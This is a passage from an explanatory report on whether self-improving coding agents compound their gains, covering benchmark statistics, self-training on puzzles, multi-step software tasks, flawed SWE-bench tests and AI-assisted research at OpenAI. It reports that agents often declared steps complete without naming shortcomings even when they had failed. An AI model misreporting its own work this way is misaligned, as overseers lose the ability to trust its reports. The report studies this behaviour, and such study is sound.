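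5. Report regressions (tasks that only the old agent solved) and costs, including the cost of the search for improvements.

Comparing the two agents task by task makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each agent attempts the same 500 tasks once, and the old agent solves 250 and the new one 275. If the two totals came from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the five-point gain would be about 3.2 points, so the gain could easily be chance. But if the new agent solved 60 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 35 that the old one solved, the standard error is only 1.9 points, and the gain is unlikely to be chance. The 35 losses are also worth examining, since they may share a cause.

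Testing one new agent many times shows whether that agent is better, but not whether the method reliably produces better agents. To test the method, researchers have to repeat the improvement process from the beginning. Few can afford to do this often, as one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost around $22,000.

Whether an improvement is worth the cost of finding it also depends on how much the agent is used. That run produced an agent that solved about 30 more tasks in every 100. If the gain held up in use, the search would cost about $73 per extra task solved after the agent had attempted 1,000 tasks, but less than a dollar after 100,000.

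### Training on easy puzzles, testing on hard ones

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, the June 2026 study discussed earlier, used several of these controls. It examined a strict closed loop, in which the model receives logic puzzles but no answers or tools. The model writes several solutions to each puzzle and judges each one several times. Training then makes the solutions it clearly accepted more likely relative to those it clearly rejected. A comparison model trains the same way but with correct verdicts, which isolates the effect of the model's own checking.

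The table shows how often Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters solved puzzles with different numbers of characters. The model trained only on puzzles with two or three characters.

| Training | 2–3 characters (%) | 4–5 characters (%) | 6–8 characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| One round with its own verdicts | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 |
| Three rounds with its own verdicts | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 |
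| One round with correct verdicts | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 |
| One round with its own, then one with correct verdicts | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 |

The gains carried over to harder puzzles. After three rounds, the model solved 19.7% of the hardest ones, nearly twice as many as before. Replacing the second and third rounds with a single round that used correct verdicts raised this to 30.2%. The model could therefore still have learned a good deal about the hard puzzles from the easy ones, but its own verdicts were not accurate enough.

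Gains were smaller when the same model trained on a more varied set of 20,000 reasoning problems, including proofs and science questions. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500, from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems involving tables, and from 31.0% to 33.2% on the logic puzzles, but did not rise on GSM8K. The benefit tapered off as the number of training problems grew to 40,000.

In the puzzle experiments, self-training raised pass@1 but left pass@32 largely unchanged, which again suggests that the model learned to use its existing ability better. None of this training involved code, where running programs might make the verdicts more accurate.

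### Building on one's own code

An agent that edits its own harness has to work with the changes its earlier versions made. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested a closely related skill on ordinary software rather than a harness. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of five to 15 steps on one codebase. In one task, the agent starts with an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and upgrades it release by release to 5.5.

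Each step has a budget of two to four hours and starts from the code the agent wrote in the previous steps, including its mistakes. Verifiers hidden from the agent check the new features, and most also check that earlier features still work. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step. The table shows the results for six of the nine models, with four attempts at each task.

| Model | Attempts that solved the task (%) | Tasks solved at least once (%) | Steps passed (%) |
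|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 56.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1 | 27.5 | 40.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1 | 21.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9 | 15.9 | 36.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 13.9 |

Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any model. The hardest kind was upgrading software through successive versions, where 2.9% of attempts across all models succeeded. These tasks also most resemble maintaining a harness over many rounds of changes.

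Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Inherited mistakes probably explain part of the difference, and task difficulty probably explains some of it too, because a task with one hard step is likely to have others. To separate these effects, researchers would have to start some agents from a correct solution to the earlier steps. Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment for future work.

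The agents were also poor judges of when they had finished. Only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit, so agents usually stopped with time left when they failed. In 2,157 final reports examined by Zeng and colleagues, agents declared the work complete, without naming any shortcoming, in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. Used as a check on the work, such a report has a J of only 0.21. Keeping only the steps with such a report would raise the share of correct work from 35% to 43%.

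Successful agents often looked for evidence outside their own expectations. On a task about TLS, a protocol for secure connections, one agent obtained an independent set of conformance tests and fixed the bugs they exposed. On a web-page layout task, by contrast, an agent passed every public test but mishandled one type of element. The public tests had only two cases of that type, while the hidden tests had 22.

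### Agents that build and tune other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the skill of improving agents more directly. In ten of the benchmark's 25 tasks, a coding agent builds a new agent from a written requirement. It can try the new agent on two example cases. The benchmark then freezes the new agent and tests it on six unseen cases. Runs that scored at least 90 out of 100 at the end of development averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

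Overfitting to the two examples is only part of the reason. The unseen cases also deliberately cover requirements that the examples leave out. However, the coding agents had the full requirement and could have tested the rest of it themselves.

In five other tasks, a coding agent tries to improve a working agent. It keeps the version with the best development score, and the benchmark runs that version and the original on the same unseen tasks, using the same model for both. If J₀ is the original's score out of 100 and J₁ the new version's, the result is

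gap closed = (J₁ − J₀) / (100 − J₀).

For example, an improvement from 40 to 43 closes 3/60, or 5%, of the gap to 100. None of the five models that acted as builders closed more than 5% on average. Only 13 of the 25 runs beat the original agent, about what one would expect if the changes were as likely to hurt as to help.

These results suggest that a good development score is weak evidence that one agent has improved another. They don't rule out gains from a longer search. The Darwin Gödel Machine tried 80 modifications per run, whereas each builder had a single session with a limited number of submissions.

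### When passing the tests is not enough

Much of the evidence on self-improving coding agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, which is now much less useful for measuring the best models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. The leading score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. It found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

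That comes to at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, which left little room to measure real progress. OpenAI's second concern was that models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions. If a test requires a detail that the issue doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix may pass while a better programmer fails. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

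Memorized solutions distort comparisons of two harnesses on the same model less than comparisons between models, because the model has memorized the same solutions under both harnesses. The gains of systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are therefore still informative, but they may partly reflect a harness that helps the model recall memorized fixes.

Even a reliable test measures only part of what developers want. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The figure is adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their patches after review.

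FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, scores code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that maintainers wrote, which covers correct behaviour, regressions, clean builds, style and the project's conventions.

Such grading sets a harder target for self-improvement than tests alone, because an agent can run a test suite thousands of times but can't work out a maintainer's preferences by running code.

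### How to test for compounding

An agent can improve over several rounds without its gains compounding. Gains compound if each improvement makes the next one larger or cheaper. Let p_t be the success rate of version t on a fixed set of unseen tasks with a fixed budget, and let c_t be the cost of producing the next version, including computation and human work. A suitable measure of ability is the logarithm of the odds of success,

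L_t = ln( p_t / (1 − p_t) ),

and the rate of improvement is

g_t = (L_{t+1} − L_t) / c_t.

Raw percentages would make progress seem to slow as scores approach 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% and one from 90% to 95% both add five points, but the second halves the failures. On the log-odds scale, the gains are 0.20 and 0.75. Gains compound if the log-odds gain, g_t, rises from version to version, while a falling g_t means diminishing returns.

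Most available results show diminishing returns. Gemma's three rounds of self-training on the logic puzzles gave log-odds gains of 0.42, 0.11 and 0.03. Socratic-SWE's gains on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 3.6 points in the first iteration to 0.4 in the fifth. The gated skill collection described earlier is an exception. Its gains were fairly steady, but they were measured on the same tasks that supplied the skills.

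g_t can fall even if the agent is becoming a better improver, because the easiest improvements usually come first and a more capable agent may face harder work. Researchers can separate these effects by having the old and new agents each modify the same starting agent with the same budget, then comparing the modified agents on unseen tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed modifier and the transfer experiments in *Hyperagents* come close to this test, and both suggest that agents can become better improvers.

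The puzzle study provides some contrary evidence about learning from self-checking. Models trained first on the easiest puzzles, then for one more round on puzzles with four or five characters. The table shows their overall accuracy. For training with the model's own verdicts, it reports the best results from four settings for how strictly the model judged.

| First round | Accuracy before second round (%) | After second round with own verdicts (%) | After second round with correct verdicts (%) |
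|---|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts | 40.7 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Correct verdicts | 46.6 | 48.0 | 53.3 |

In this experiment, the better puzzle solver gained less from checking its own work. It started at 46.6% and gained only 1.4 points from its own verdicts, compared with 4.1 for the weaker model. It still had room to improve, because correct verdicts raised its score by 6.7 points.

Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over many rounds. If each gain is 60% as large as the one before and the first is 10 units, the total can never exceed 25. If each gain is instead 10% larger than the last, the gains double about every seven rounds. An experiment with two or three rounds and a few dozen tasks can't reliably tell these cases apart.

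### AI research under human direction

AI companies already use coding agents to help build later models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measures this work at OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

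These increases are large, but they don't measure the agents' ability alone. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The agents may also have used more computation. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI says the rise may reflect more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes to the models' behaviour and harnesses. Two dates also give only one rate of improvement, so they can't show whether that rate is rising.

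The process also differs from a closed loop because people make the main decisions. OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains that people choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, halt or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. In the six months before that September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. These interventions supply outside information, which a closed loop would lack, about what is worth doing and whether the agent has done it correctly.

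Human direction also limits how much faster research becomes. Suppose agents make half of the work ten times faster and leave the other half unchanged. Research then takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a constraint.

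The term "recursive self-improvement" is used in different senses, which can obscure this difference. EconoTimes describes it as AI helping to speed up the development of later AI systems, which is already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement as a stage at which systems can build their own successors entirely. A company could make much faster progress in the first sense without having an agent that can reliably judge its own improvements.

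Progress could still compound across a whole laboratory, with people, agents and computing power together producing better agents. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability. It seems linked to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and may be weaker for tasks where correctness is hard to verify. But a single advance in training methods could produce such an acceleration without any feedback loop. The trend is also becoming harder to measure, according to the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has proposed that laboratories publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. To test for compounding, these would need to include the computation and human work behind each advance as well as the agents' success rates.
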